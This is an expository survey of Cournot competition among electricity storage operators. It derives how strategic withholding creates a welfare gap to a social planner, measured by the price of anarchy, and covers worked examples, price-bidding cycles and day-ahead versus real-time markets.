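# Cournot competition among electricity storage operators and the welfare gap to a social planner

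## How storage earns money and how the models measure a welfare gap

Electricity storage operators buy power when it is cheap, store it in a battery or behind a dam, and sell it when it is expensive. When there are only a few operators, each large enough to move the market price, economists often model their rivalry as Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to trade and the market sets the price. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced the model in 1838, applying it to two sellers of spring water. For storage, the model predicts that large operators trade too little. The welfare gap is how much less society benefits as a result than it could if a single planner ran the same equipment for society's benefit.

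Buying low and selling high in this way is called arbitrage, and it is the main job of large batteries in the United States. For 2024, operators reported using 66% of battery capacity for arbitrage among other things and 41% primarily for it, according to pv magazine's *Arbitrage remains leading use case for US grid-scale batteries* (2025). Another 24% was used primarily for frequency regulation, which keeps the grid stable from moment to moment. California's fleet grew from about 0.5 GW in 2020 to 13 GW in December 2024, according to the *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) from CAISO, the state's grid operator. By March 2026, California had 15.07 GW and Texas 15.75 GW, against typical demand of roughly 20–40 GW and 40–70 GW respectively, according to *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues, 2024). Fleets of that size can move prices,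 but whether any one owner can do so depends on how many owners share the fleet.

### Net demand, prices and generation cost

Net demand is electricity demand minus wind and solar output, excluding any charging or discharging by storage. Conventional power stations and storage together have to meet it. In California, net demand is lowest around noon, when solar output is high, and peaks at about seven or eight in the evening, when people are home and the sun has set. The difference between the low and the peak grew between 2019 and 2023 as the state added solar capacity.

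Power stations differ in what it costs them to produce one more megawatt-hour (MWh). Line them up from cheapest to dearest and the result is the inverse supply curve, which gives the market price as a function of the quantity that generators must produce. Much of the theory uses a straight line,

p(q) = α + βq,

where q is that quantity and β is the rise in price for each extra unit. Anunrojwong and colleagues found California's 2024 data close to linear over most of the observed range, with a steeper stretch at very high demand.

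Most wholesale markets use uniform pricing, in which every generator that runs receives the same price, set by the most expensive one needed. If generators bid their true costs, the height of the supply curve at any quantity is the cost of the next unit, so total generation cost is the area under the curve up to the quantity produced. The basic models justify this condition by assuming many small generators without market power, which leaves storage as the only source of distortion. To support that assumption, Anunrojwong and colleagues cite California's market monitors, who reported average markups over cost of 2.5% to 3.6% in 2021–2023.

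When storage moves one MWh from a low-price hour to a high-price hour, generators produce one more MWh in the first hour, at a cost equal to that hour's price, and one less in the second, which saves that hour's price. The net saving in generation cost is therefore the price spread, the difference between the price at which storage sells and the price at which it buys. Energy losses reduce this saving. A device that returns 80% of the energy it takes in must buy 1.25 MWh for each MWh it sells, so the high price must be more than 25% above the low price for the trade to save anything.

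The spread is also the operator's income, and it varies with conditions storage owners do not control. Net market revenue for batteries in California fell from $78 per kW of capacity in 2023 to $53 in 2024. CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring update* (2025) attributes the drop largely to lower loads and peak prices.

### Why size changes the incentive

A price-taker is a firm that is too small to affect the price, or that acts as if it were. When it moves one more MWh, it earns the spread, which is also what society saves, so its incentive at the margin matches society's. In *Welfare Impacts of Electricity Storage and the Implications of Ownership Structure*, Ramteen Sioshansi points out that arbitrage profit is more than a transfer from somebody else, because it represents the value of replacing expensive peak generation with cheaper off-peak generation.

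A large operator's trades change prices. Its purchases raise the low price and its sales reduce the high one, so each extra MWh narrows the spread on every unit it moves. Suppose it already moves 100 MWh at a spread of $40 per MWh, and one more MWh would narrow the spread by 20 cents. The extra MWh saves society about $40. The operator earns about $40 on it but loses $20 on the other 100 MWh, for a net gain of about $20. It stops expanding when that net gain reaches zero, although the spread is still positive and moving more energy would still save society money. The operator is then withholding, which means moving less energy between periods than the planner would, even though it has the capacity to move more.

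The $20 the operator loses goes to the other parties in the market, as Sioshansi's two-hour model shows. In the model, consumers use l₁ in the low-price hour and l₂ in the high-price hour regardless of price, and the price rises by c for each extra unit generated. If storage moves δ units without energy losses, the accounts change as follows.

| Party | Change when storage moves δ units |
|---|---|
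| Consumers | cδ(l₂ − l₁) |
| Generators | −cδ(l₂ − l₁) + cδ² |
| Storage operator | cδ(l₂ − l₁) − 2cδ² |
| Society | cδ(l₂ − l₁) − cδ² |

Consumers gain because the lower peak price applies to more units than the higher off-peak price does. Most of that gain comes out of generators' revenue. The remainder, cδ², is a net benefit to consumers and generators together that storage creates but its owner does not collect. In this model, that uncollected benefit is the whole difference between price-taking and price-making storage. It grows with the square of the amount moved, so it is negligible for a tiny battery, but a fleet that moves ten times as much electricity creates a hundred times the benefit.

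Sioshansi cites earlier work with colleagues on PJM, a large wholesale market in the eastern United States, which estimated that 1 GW of storage smoothed prices enough to reduce the value of arbitrage by more than 20%. Consumers gained $16–35 million a year and generators lost $14–31 million.

In *Impact of storage competition on energy markets* (Cruise, Flatley and Zachary, 2016), the price effect of a trade depends on how strongly everyone else's supply and demand respond to price, so no fixed number of megawatts makes an operator a price-maker. The same battery changes the price only slightly when generators can easily produce more and consumers readily cut back, but by a lot when neither responds much.

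Cruise and colleagues tested this on half-hourly British prices for 2014, with a store modelled on Dinorwig, a pumped-hydro plant in Wales that fills in about five hours and returns 75% of the energy it takes in. When its trades had little or no effect on prices, the profit-maximising store filled and emptied roughly once a day. As they raised the price effect, which is equivalent to making the store bigger, the day–night spread shrank and the full daily cycles stopped. Eventually neither the power limit nor the energy limit constrained the store. A planner would also leave part of a big enough store idle, because it stops trading once prices have levelled out, so only a comparison with the planner shows how much of the idle capacity is withholding.

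### The game and the planner

When there are several large operators, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses a quantity, taking its rivals' quantities as given. A storage operator's quantity is a schedule of how much to charge or discharge in each hour of the day, within the limits of its equipment. A set of schedules is a Nash equilibrium if no firm can gain by changing only its own.

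Real bids usually contain prices as well as quantities, so the Cournot assumption needs justification. Cruise and colleagues consider two alternatives. If stores competed on price, identical firms would undercut each other until profits disappeared, and none could recover its set-up cost. If they submitted full curves of quantities against prices, the problem would become unmanageable beyond two periods. Cruise and colleagues therefore use quantities and regard the resulting profits as a reasonable upper bound on what stores might earn in practice, which suggests that Cournot models may overstate market power. Abate, Keles and colleagues (2025), in *Bidding strategies for energy storage operators in a 100% renewable electricity market*, give a reason specific to their setting, a future Danish market supplied only by renewables. Wind and solar farms there offer their output at or near zero,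 so storage operators exert market power mainly by shifting quantities between hours. Some markets also let battery owners commit to quantities directly, which is known as self-scheduling.

Competition reduces withholding because each firm considers only the loss on its own trades. If five equal firms split the 100 MWh from the earlier example, an extra MWh still narrows the spread by 20 cents, but the firm that trades it loses $4 on its other 20 MWh instead of $20 on 100. As the number of firms grows, each comes closer to being a price-taker. Sioshansi proves that a perfectly competitive market of independent storage owners reaches the social optimum. In the linear model, the worst-case loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number of firms. Profit shrinks too. Cruise and colleagues show that, with no energy losses and no binding limits on the equipment, prices equalise over time and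 the stores earn nothing as the number of firms grows without bound.

Under Cournot competition, stores trade more than a cartel that maximises joint profit would, but less than a planner that maximises welfare would. Cruise and colleagues describe competing stores as trading too much because they compare them with the cartel, while Sioshansi compares them with the planner and describes them as underusing their storage. Withholding always refers to the comparison with the planner.

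The planner benchmark is the outcome when one authority runs the same storage fleet to maximise total welfare. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis, 2026) makes the strictest comparison, in which the planner and the private operator differ only in their objective. Both choose from the same set of feasible schedules, with the same limits on power, energy capacity and how fast output can change, and both must return the battery to its starting charge at the end of the cycle. Their schedules can respond only to demand observed so far.

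The planner has the same batteries as the market. Total capacity, the number of firms and the size of each are fixed in advance, so the gap measures how well the market uses an existing fleet, not whether anyone would have built it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the planner smooths demand completely, the price spread disappears, and the battery earns no revenue. An owner whose battery was dispatched that way would need other income to pay for the equipment.

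### Two measures of loss

Total welfare adds up what everyone gets: consumers' benefit from electricity minus what they pay, generators' revenue minus their production costs, and the storage operator's revenue minus what it spends on charging. Anunrojwong and colleagues set out the accounts. Write U for consumers' benefit, C for generation cost, and P for net payments made by consumers (P_L) or received by generators (P_G) and the battery (P_B). Then

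welfare = (U − P_L) + (P_G − C) + P_B.

Generators and the battery receive everything consumers pay, so P_L = P_G + P_B. These payments cancel in total welfare, which leaves U − C. A higher price moves money from some people to others, and it changes total welfare only if it changes how much electricity people use or which power stations run.

If demand is inelastic, meaning that people use the same amount whatever the price, and the system serves all of it, U is constant and minimising generation cost is the same as maximising welfare. Inelastic demand is a fair approximation over a few hours, since most households pay a retail rate that does not follow the wholesale price. Where demand responds to price, the planner also has to weigh the value of the electricity, because a schedule could cut generation cost simply by leaving some consumers without power. Abate and colleagues do this with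 a demand curve built from actual bids in western Denmark.

The first measure of loss is the price of anarchy, storage value under the planner divided by storage value at the Nash equilibrium. Storage value means the welfare gain, or generation cost saved, compared with having no storage. With inelastic demand,

price of anarchy = (cost without storage − cost under the planner) / (cost without storage − cost at equilibrium).

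A price of anarchy of 1 means no loss. Anunrojwong and colleagues subtract the no-storage cost because most generation cost is unavoidable, so a ratio of total costs would be close to 1 however much of storage's value was lost. The share of storage value lost is 1 − 1/(price of anarchy), so a price of anarchy of 4/3, the worst case for a single operator in the linear model, means that a quarter of the value is lost. Sioshansi reports losses directly as a share of the optimal gains. In a simulation of Texas in 2005 with two independent storage owners, losses stayed below 12%, equivalent to a price of anarchy of at most about 1.14.

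The second measure is the planner's welfare minus equilibrium welfare, as a share of total welfare, which is everything that consumers, generators and storage operators gain from the electricity market. It is nearly always a much smaller number. Suppose a system serves 200,000 MWh a day at a generation cost of $10 million without storage, $9.6 million with storage under a planner and $9.7 million with storage at equilibrium. Storage saves $0.4 million under the planner and $0.3 million at equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. If consumers value each MWh at $5,000, their benefit is $1 billion a day, and the $100,000 welfare gap is about 0.01% of total welfare.

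That $5,000 is an assumption, and the second measure is very sensitive to it. If demand were completely inelastic, consumers would pay any price and their surplus would be infinite. Sioshansi avoids this by capping the value of electricity at the "value of lost load", an estimate of what consumers would pay to avoid losing supply. Empirical estimates range from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars per MWh. Doubling the figure halves the gap as a share of total welfare, even though operators behave the same way and power stations burn no more fuel. The price of anarchy does not change, because the consumers' benefit is the same in all three cases and cancels out in the subtraction.

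Abate and colleagues put the efficiency loss with three operators at less than 1% of total welfare. They call this consistent with earlier bounds on the price of anarchy, but the two figures have different denominators. A loss that is a small share of total welfare can be a large share of the value storage adds. If storage adds 2% to total welfare, operators could waste a quarter of that value and the gap would still be only 0.5% of total welfare.

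The price of anarchy has weaknesses too. It doesn't measure the absolute size of the welfare loss, so a ratio of 1.3 for a small battery fleet may mean a smaller loss than 1.05 for a very large one. It also becomes very large as the equilibrium gain approaches zero, and Jiang and colleagues set it to infinity when the planner could have raised welfare but profit-seeking storage leaves society no better off than having no storage.

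## The linear model with any number of storage firms

The simplest version of the storage game has two hours. Demand is l₁ in the off-peak hour and l₂ in the peak hour. Both are known in advance and do not depend on price. Generators have the linear supply curve p = α + βq. Batteries lose no energy and are large enough that capacity never limits a firm. Each of n identical firms chooses a quantity xᵢ of energy to move from the off-peak hour to the peak hour, and X is the total across firms.

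### Solving the model

Moving X units raises the off-peak price by βX and lowers the peak price by the same amount, so the spread shrinks from β(l₂ − l₁) to β(l₂ − l₁ − 2X). Each further unit saves society the current spread. A planner therefore keeps moving energy until the spread is zero, which happens when generators produce the same amount in both hours. Call the planner's quantity X*. Then

X* = (l₂ − l₁)/2, and the spread at any total X is 2β(X* − X).

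A firm also counts the loss on its own trades. One more unit earns firm i the spread, 2β(X* − X), but costs it 2βxᵢ on the units it was already moving. The firm stops when the gain and the cost are equal:

xᵢ = X* − X.

In equilibrium, each firm moves a quantity equal to the shortfall between the firms' total and the planner's quantity X*. This shortfall is the same for every firm, so all n firms move the same quantity x. Their total, nx, plus the shortfall, x, equals X*, so x = X*/(n + 1). Together, the firms move n/(n + 1) of the planner's quantity.

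Storage value is the sum of the spreads on all the units moved, from the first to the last. That sum is

V(X) = β[X*² − (X* − X)²],

so the planner achieves βX*² and the firms fall short of it by β(X* − X)². Since X* − X is X*/(n + 1), four results follow:

- Together the firms move n/(n + 1) of what the planner moves.
- They leave 1/(n + 1) of the original price spread.
- They lose 1/(n + 1)² of storage value.
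- The price of anarchy is 1/(1 − 1/(n + 1)²), which simplifies to (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)).

The welfare loss is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in quantity because the trades that firms leave out are the least valuable ones. The first unit moved saves the full original spread, while the last unit the planner moves saves almost nothing. A monopolist therefore achieves three-quarters of the planner's total savings by moving half of the planner's quantity.

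Over a longer day with the same supply line in every hour, the planner still flattens demand completely, and each firm trades 1/(n + 1) of the planner's amount in each hour. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which demand follows a smooth wave over the day. The monopolist trades half as much as the planner at every moment and saves 3/8 of a unit of cost, while the planner saves 1/2, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. They also prove that the n-firm formula remains the worst case with random demand and limits on the equipment. Cruise and colleagues let the slope of the price line differ from hour to hour and allow for energy losses, and they also find that each unconstrained store trades a quantity proportional to 1/(n + 1).

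### A worked example

Let the price in dollars per MWh be 10 + 2q, where q is generation in GW, and let demand be 20 GW for one off-peak hour and 40 GW for one peak hour. Without storage, the off-peak price is $50 and the peak price is $90. Each GWh that storage moves from the off-peak hour to the peak hour raises the off-peak price by $2 and lowers the peak price by $2.

| Who runs the storage | Energy moved (GWh) | Off-peak and peak price ($/MWh) | Total storage profit | Generation cost saved | Cut in consumers' bills |
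|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 5 | 60 and 80 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Two firms | 6.67 | 63.33 and 76.67 | $88,900 | $177,800 | $266,700 |
| Three firms | 7.5 | 65 and 75 | $75,000 | $187,500 | $300,000 |
| Planner | 10 | 70 and 70 | $0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Serving the two hours costs $2.6 million without storage, $2.4 million under the planner and $2.45 million under the monopolist. The monopolist therefore wastes $50,000, which is 25% of the $200,000 that storage could save but only about 2% of generation cost.

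As the number of firms n grows, consumers' bill savings approach the planner's level more slowly than cost savings do. The cut in bills is proportional to the energy moved, so consumers miss 1/(n + 1) of the possible saving, while the share of the cost saving lost is 1/(n + 1)². Three firms achieve 94% of the planner's cost saving but only 75% of the planner's cut in bills. Of the $100,000 that consumers miss, storage firms earn $75,000 as profit, generators keep $12,500 and $12,500 is wasted.

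The example also shows why firms might want to collude and why they would find it hard. If two firms maximized their joint profit, each would move 2.5 GWh and earn $50,000, compared with about $44,400 in equilibrium. But if one firm keeps to 2.5 GWh, the other maximizes its own profit by moving 3.75 GWh. It then earns $56,250, and its partner's profit drops to $37,500. The Cournot prediction assumes that nothing enforces such an agreement.

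### How many firms are enough

Because the model has no capacity limit, the planner's quantity is the same however many firms there are. Going from one firm to two splits control of the storage without adding any. The table gives the results for up to ten equal firms.

| Firms | Share of planner's quantity moved | Share of original spread left | Share of storage value lost | Price of anarchy | Total profit relative to one firm |
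|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.333 | 100% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 1.125 | 89% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 1.067 | 75% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 1.042 | 64% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.029 | 56% |
| 6 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 1.021 | 49% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1.016 | 44% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 1.013 | 40% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.010 | 36% |
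| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.008 | 33% |

Keeping the loss to a share ε of storage value takes at least 1/√ε − 1 firms. Three firms are enough to keep the loss below 10%, four to keep it below 5%, and nine to bring it down to 1%. The second firm recovers about 14% of storage value, more than all later firms combined, which can recover only the remaining 11%. A regulator who cares about consumers' bills needs many more firms, since it takes 19 to bring the saving on bills within 5% of what the planner would deliver.

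The last column of the table uses a formula from Cruise and colleagues, who show that n unconstrained stores together earn 4n/(n + 1)² times the profit of a single store. They also ran the game on British prices for 2014, dividing one store modelled on Dinorwig equally between two owners and then among three. Total profit fell by 9% and 20%, compared with 11% and 25% in the formula. The formula overstates the fall because limits on power and capacity leave the owners less able to reduce each other's profits by trading. Competition brings the market closer to the planner's outcome, but it also makes storage less attractive to build.

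Like storage firms in this model, ordinary Cournot producers with equal, constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve lose 1/(n + 1)² of the greatest possible welfare gain. The two problems have the same structure. A storage firm sells the service of moving energy from one hour to another, and the spread is the price of that service. In the example, the spread falls by $4 with each GWh moved, just as the price falls along a demand curve, and the service costs the firm nothing to provide.

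Older results therefore suggest caution in using the table, because the number of firms is a good guide to the welfare loss only if the firms are similar. *Welfare Losses Under Cournot Competition* (2008) confirms that the loss is small with as few as five identical firms, for a class of demand curves that includes straight lines. But it also constructs markets with unequal firms or fixed costs in which the loss can approach 100%.

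### Why there is only one equilibrium

If the game had several equilibria, each would have its own welfare gap, and we could not tell which to expect. The two-hour model has only one equilibrium, because each firm's condition requires it to move the same quantity as the others. Uniqueness is less obvious when firms schedule a whole day and face equipment limits.

Jiang and colleagues settle the matter with a potential function, a single quantity that rises or falls in step with each firm's own profit. In the two-hour model it is

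Φ = V(X) − β(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²).

If one firm changes its quantity while the others keep theirs, Φ changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. Suppose that in the example one firm is moving 5 GWh and a second is idle, so Φ is $100,000. If the second firm starts moving 2.5 GWh, the spread falls to $10 and the second firm earns $25,000, so Φ rises to $125,000. The first firm's profit halves, but this loss is not part of the change in Φ because only the second firm changed its quantity.

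A Nash equilibrium is therefore a point from which no firm can raise Φ by changing its own schedule. With a linear supply curve, Φ is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Because Φ is also smooth, any point that no firm can improve on alone must be that maximum, so there is exactly one equilibrium. It must also be symmetric, because if two identical firms had different schedules at the maximum, swapping the schedules would leave Φ unchanged and give a second maximum.

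When each firm maximises its own profit, the firms together maximise the potential function Φ, which is total storage value minus a penalty on their individual quantities. When n equal firms share a total of X, the penalty is βX²/n. For a given X, it is largest for a monopolist and shrinks as the number of firms grows, so with many firms, maximising Φ is almost the same as maximising storage value.

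Firms can reach the equilibrium without calculating any of this. Suppose two firms take turns, each choosing its best quantity given the other's current quantity. The first moves 5 GWh, the second responds with 2.5, the first cuts back to 3.75, the second increases to 3.125, and both approach 3.33. Every step raises Φ, so the quantities cannot cycle.

Cruise and colleagues had already used a version of this argument in 2016. They showed that, with linear prices, the equilibrium minimises a single bowl-shaped function, even when the stores differ in size and efficiency. For more general price curves, they proved that an equilibrium exists but left open whether there could be more than one.

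### When firms bid prices instead of quantities

The formulas so far apply to firms that choose quantities, which self-scheduling allows. Battery owners often submit bids instead that state the prices at which they will buy and sell.

Anunrojwong and colleagues note that a battery bidding in this way can still trade any quantity it wants, as long as it is the only strategic player. In the example, a monopolist that wants to move 5 GWh can bid to buy 5 GWh at any price up to $70 and offer to sell 5 GWh at any price above $70. It then buys at $60 and sells at $80, the same trade it would have made by choosing the quantity directly.

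That answer works for a monopolist but doesn't extend to several strategic firms, because the form of rivals' bids affects what a firm can gain by expanding. In the Cournot game, rivals' quantities stay fixed when a firm expands. If rivals instead submit schedules that offer less storage at narrower spreads, they trade less as the spread narrows, so the expanding firm loses less on its existing trades. Such schedules should bring the market closer to the planner's outcome than the Cournot formulas suggest, which fits the view of Cruise and colleagues that Cournot profits are an upper bound.

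Pure price competition, which economists call Bertrand competition, is at the far end of this range and drives the profits of identical firms to zero. If two firms in the example could each move 10 GWh and competed in this way, they would do as well as the planner, so four or nine firms would not be needed.

That result depends on each firm being able to serve the whole market alone. *Price and capacity competition in balancing markets with energy storage* (Taylor, Mathieu and colleagues, 2015) studies firms that cannot, in the market that corrects short-term mismatches between supply and demand. Each storage firm names a price, and the system operator uses the cheapest storage first. Conventional reserves are available at a higher fixed price, which acts as a ceiling on storage prices.

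The outcome depends on how much spare capacity the firms have. If they can always handle the mismatch even without any one of them, competition drives the price down to zero, the assumed running cost of storage. If the mismatch always exhausts every firm's capacity, no firm has a reason to undercut, and all charge the ceiling price. Between those extremes, firms generally have no stable fixed prices. A firm can take a rival's business by charging slightly less, but once prices are low enough, a firm earns more by charging the ceiling price and serving the demand the others cannot. The only equilibrium is then for firms to vary their prices at random. Taylor and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their model.

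*Storage or No Storage* (2019) reaches a similar result for two renewable energy suppliers that bid prices in a local market. When both own storage, they have stable prices if demand is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, but not if it is between the two.

*On the Stability of Strategic Energy Storage Operation in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Navon, Belikov and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a settled storage market. In its model, each firm bids only the difference it requires between its charging and discharging prices. The system operator then runs power stations and storage at the lowest total cost. Conventional power stations cannot go below a minimum output, so on a sunny day with low demand, storage has to absorb surplus energy.

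Suppose that the surplus is 10 GWh, that firm 1 can store 8 GWh and firm 2 can store 6 GWh, and that the highest permitted bid is $100 per MWh. The operator fills the store with the lower bid first. Starting near $100, the firms undercut each other in small steps. Firm 1 stores 8 GWh if its bid is lower and still stores 4 GWh if its bid is higher, because firm 2 can take only 6 GWh of the surplus. Storing 8 GWh at $50 and storing 4 GWh at $100 both bring in $400,000. So once firm 1 would have to bid below $50 to undercut firm 2, it raises its bid to $100 instead. Firm 2 then raises its own bid to just under $100, and the cycle starts again.

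Navon and colleagues prove that two firms can keep taking turns in this way forever. The proof assumes surplus energy that power stations cannot offset by cutting output, and rivals too small to absorb all of it. It also assumes that bids stay high enough throughout the cycle for the operator to use storage only for the surplus. At lower bids, the operator would also buy storage for ordinary arbitrage, which would give the firms a reason to keep their bids down. High bids therefore transfer money from consumers to storage owners and also prevent arbitrage that would have reduced generation costs.

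They then simulated the game using California's demand and generation on a spring day in 2021, varying the amount of solar power and storage. In the duopoly, one firm owned two-thirds of the storage. When power stations were flexible, bids settled at moderate levels, in line with the marginal cost of conventional generation. When power stations were inflexible, a monopolist bid the maximum, and two firms' bids sometimes never settled if storage was scarce. This was more likely with more solar power and less likely with more storage.

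In the Cournot game, by contrast, two firms taking turns choosing quantities always converge to the equilibrium. The price game still has an equilibrium despite the cycle, because Navon and colleagues let firms choose from a finite list of bids, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The cycle suggests that bids will be erratic on days with a large surplus and little spare storage. On days when each firm has storage to spare, price bidding suggests a smaller loss than the Cournot table gives.

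A lower cap on bids makes the cycle less likely, because returning to the cap then earns less. In the simulations, the share of cases with a stable outcome rose as the cap fell. A cap can also arise without a regulator. If the operator can pay solar farms to switch off, or consumers to use more power at midday, storage firms cannot charge more than those alternatives cost.

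## Uncertain demand and two successive markets

The models so far assume that everyone knows demand in advance and that each hour's electricity is traded only once. In United States wholesale markets, it is traded twice. A day-ahead market uses forecasts to schedule generators and storage for each hour of the next day, and a real-time market then covers the difference between forecast and actual demand. A storage operator can therefore choose when to sell as well as how much, and can respond to surprises during the day. Anunrojwong and colleagues solve the Cournot game for this arrangement and find that the losses in the one-market linear model are an upper limit, and that the operator of a large battery withholds less when it can trade twice.

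### Prices in the two markets

Net demand in hour t is a random quantity D_t with mean μ_t. The day-ahead market serves the mean, and the real-time market covers the deviation D_t − μ_t. Only fast generators, which make up a share k_f of all generators at every cost level, can change their output at such short notice. Slow generators keep to their day-ahead schedules.

The supply curve is the straight line used before. If generators sell a quantity d day-ahead and must produce an extra e in real time, then

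day-ahead price = α + βd,

real-time price = day-ahead price + (β/k_f)e.

Discharging storage reduces d in the day-ahead market and e in the real-time market. With k_f = 1/2, only half the generators can supply an extra GW of demand in real time, so it raises the real-time price twice as much as it would have raised the day-ahead price.

The equations come from *The Role of Strategic Load Participants in Two-Stage Settlement Electricity Markets* (You, Gayme and Mallada, 2019), which fits them to New York prices for 2018. An extra unit of demand moved the real-time price about 2.1 times as much as the day-ahead price, which corresponds to a k_f of about 0.47.

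Uncertainty now costs money in itself. Without storage, the expected generation cost in hour t is

αμ_t + (β/2)μ_t² + (β/2k_f)Var(D_t).

The last term arises because each extra MWh costs more than the one before, so an unexpected rise in demand adds more to cost than an equal fall saves. The term grows as the share of fast generators shrinks.

### What the planner does

In the day-ahead market, the planner uses storage to flatten expected demand. Storage discharges μ_t − μ̄ in each hour, where μ_t is expected demand in hour t and μ̄ is its average over the day, and charges when this difference is negative. Generators then plan to produce the same amount in every hour, and the planner has no predictable trades left to make in the real-time market.

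During the day, the planner spreads each demand surprise as evenly as it can over the remaining hours. Suppose three hours are left, demand in the current hour is 3 GW above forecast, and the forecasts for the other two hours have not changed. Storage discharges 2 GW now and recharges 1 GW in each of the next two hours, so generators produce 1 GW more than planned in all three. If the surprise also means that demand will be 3 GW higher in both later hours, storage does not adjust, because the increase is already even. The planner cannot smooth perfectly, since it must act before it knows later demand and must return the battery to its starting charge.

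### How one profit-seeking battery differs

To see what a single owner does, take the two-hour model with known demand. The planner would move X* from the off-peak hour to the peak hour. The owner moves x in the day-ahead market and a further r in real time. The day-ahead spread is 2β(X* − x), and the real-time spread is smaller by 2βr/k_f, because the real-time trades narrow it further. The owner's profit is each quantity multiplied by its own spread:

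2βx(X* − x) + 2βr(X* − x − r/k_f).

A real-time trade narrows only the real-time spread, since the day-ahead trades already have their price. A day-ahead trade narrows both spreads. The owner therefore saves some of its sales for real time even when nothing is uncertain. Profit is highest when r = k_f(X* − x)/2 and X* − x − r = x, which gives

x = X*(2 − k_f)/(4 − k_f) and r = X*k_f/(4 − k_f).

The owner moves 2X*/(4 − k_f) in total, so it withholds a fraction (2 − k_f)/(4 − k_f) of the planner's quantity. It trades a share k_f/2 of the energy it moves in the real-time market, where the planner would make no predictable trades. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that the same proportions apply to expected discharge in every hour of a longer day with uncertain demand.

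How much the owner withholds and how much it delays depend on the share of generators that are slow. If nearly all are slow, even a small real-time sale changes the real-time price a lot, so the owner makes almost all its sales day-ahead and withholds half, as in the one-market model. If nearly all are fast, it divides its sales equally between the two markets and withholds only a third.

The owner also responds too weakly to unexpected demand. In every hour, its response is exactly half the planner's, whatever the value of k_f. The day-ahead market has closed by the time a surprise occurs, so the owner is a monopolist in a single market. In the one-market linear model, a monopolist trades half as much as the planner. In the three-hour example, the owner discharges 1 GW instead of 2 GW and then recharges 0.5 GW in each later hour. Generators have to produce 2 GW more than planned in the first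 hour.

### Why the loss is between 11% and 25%

To bound the loss, Anunrojwong and colleagues divide storage value into a part that comes from predictable differences between hours and a part that comes from surprises. Under the planner it is

β[A/2 + S/(2k_f)].

A is the sum of the squared gaps between each hour's expected demand and the daily average. S is the sum of the expected squares of the planner's real-time trades, so it measures how much of the random variation storage can smooth. The two parts add because surprises average zero and prices are linear.

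On surprises, the owner trades half the planner's quantity and so loses a quarter of the value, just as a monopolist does in one market. On predictable differences, the share it loses is

[(2 − k_f)/(4 − k_f)]² + k_f(1 − k_f)/(4 − k_f)².

The squared term is the cost of withholding. The other term is the direct cost of delay, which arises because fast generators alone must adjust to trades that all generators could have planned for. This direct cost is at most 1/48, or about 2%, of the predictable value. Nearly all of the loss comes from withholding, although delay is the more visible distortion.

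| Share of fast generators | Planner's quantity withheld | Share of sales made in real time | Loss on predictable value | Loss on surprise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| One half | 42.9% | 25% | 20.4% | 25% |
| Near 1 | 33.3% | 50% | 11.1% | 25% |

The overall loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by each part's share of the planner's storage value. If half the generators are fast and predictable differences supply 80% of the value, the overall loss is 21.3% and the price of anarchy is 1.27. Both losses always lie between 11.1% and 25%, so the price of anarchy for one battery always lies between 9/8 and 4/3.

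These limits hold for any probability distribution of demand, including one in which high demand on a hot afternoon makes high demand that evening more likely. A market reaches the upper limit when expected demand is the same in every hour, so that storage is useful only for absorbing unexpected changes in demand. It approaches the lower limit when demand is fully predictable and nearly all generators are fast.

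### Several firms

With n identical firms there is again exactly one equilibrium, and all three distortions shrink:

- The firms withhold (n + 1 − nk_f)/((n + 1)² − nk_f) of the planner's expected quantity.
- They make k_f/(n + 1) of their expected sales in real time.
- Their combined response to surprises falls short of the planner's by 1/(n + 1).

The price of anarchy lies between 1 + 1/[n(n + 1)(n² + n + 2)] and 1 + 1/[n(n + 2)]. The upper limit is the formula from the one-market model, and the lower limit is the same formula with n(n + 1) in place of n. So when demand is predictable and nearly all generators are fast, n firms trading in two markets have the same price of anarchy as n(n + 1) firms trading in one.

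| Firms | Largest possible loss of storage value | Smallest possible loss | One-market firms that would give the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 11.1% | 2.0% | 6 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 12 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 30 |

The number of firms predicts the welfare loss less well than it did with one market, because the range of losses for two or three firms is wide. Two firms might waste a ninth of the value of storage or a fiftieth, depending on how flexible the generators are and how much of that value comes from responding to demand surprises. The second market cannot reduce the loss from surprises, because firms cannot sell their response to a surprise a day ahead.

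### Why a second market works like another competitor

One battery in two markets matches two firms in one market because, once the day-ahead market has closed, the owner's further sales cannot lower the price of its earlier ones. The owner therefore treats the remaining spread much as a new rival would. In the example with prices of 10 + 2q and demand of 20 and 40 GW, a single owner facing fast generators moves 3.33 GWh day-ahead and another 3.33 GWh in real time. Two firms in one market would move the same total, 6.67 GWh, and save the same $177,800 in generation cost.

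But the single owner earns $133,300, while two firms in one market would earn only $88,900 between them. Consumers also save less. They buy their forecast demand at day-ahead prices, and the owner's small day-ahead sales leave those prices far apart, so their bills fall by only $133,300. Two firms in one market would cut bills by $266,700, and even a monopolist restricted to one market would cut them by $200,000. Giving a monopolist a second market therefore lowers generation cost but raises consumers' bills.

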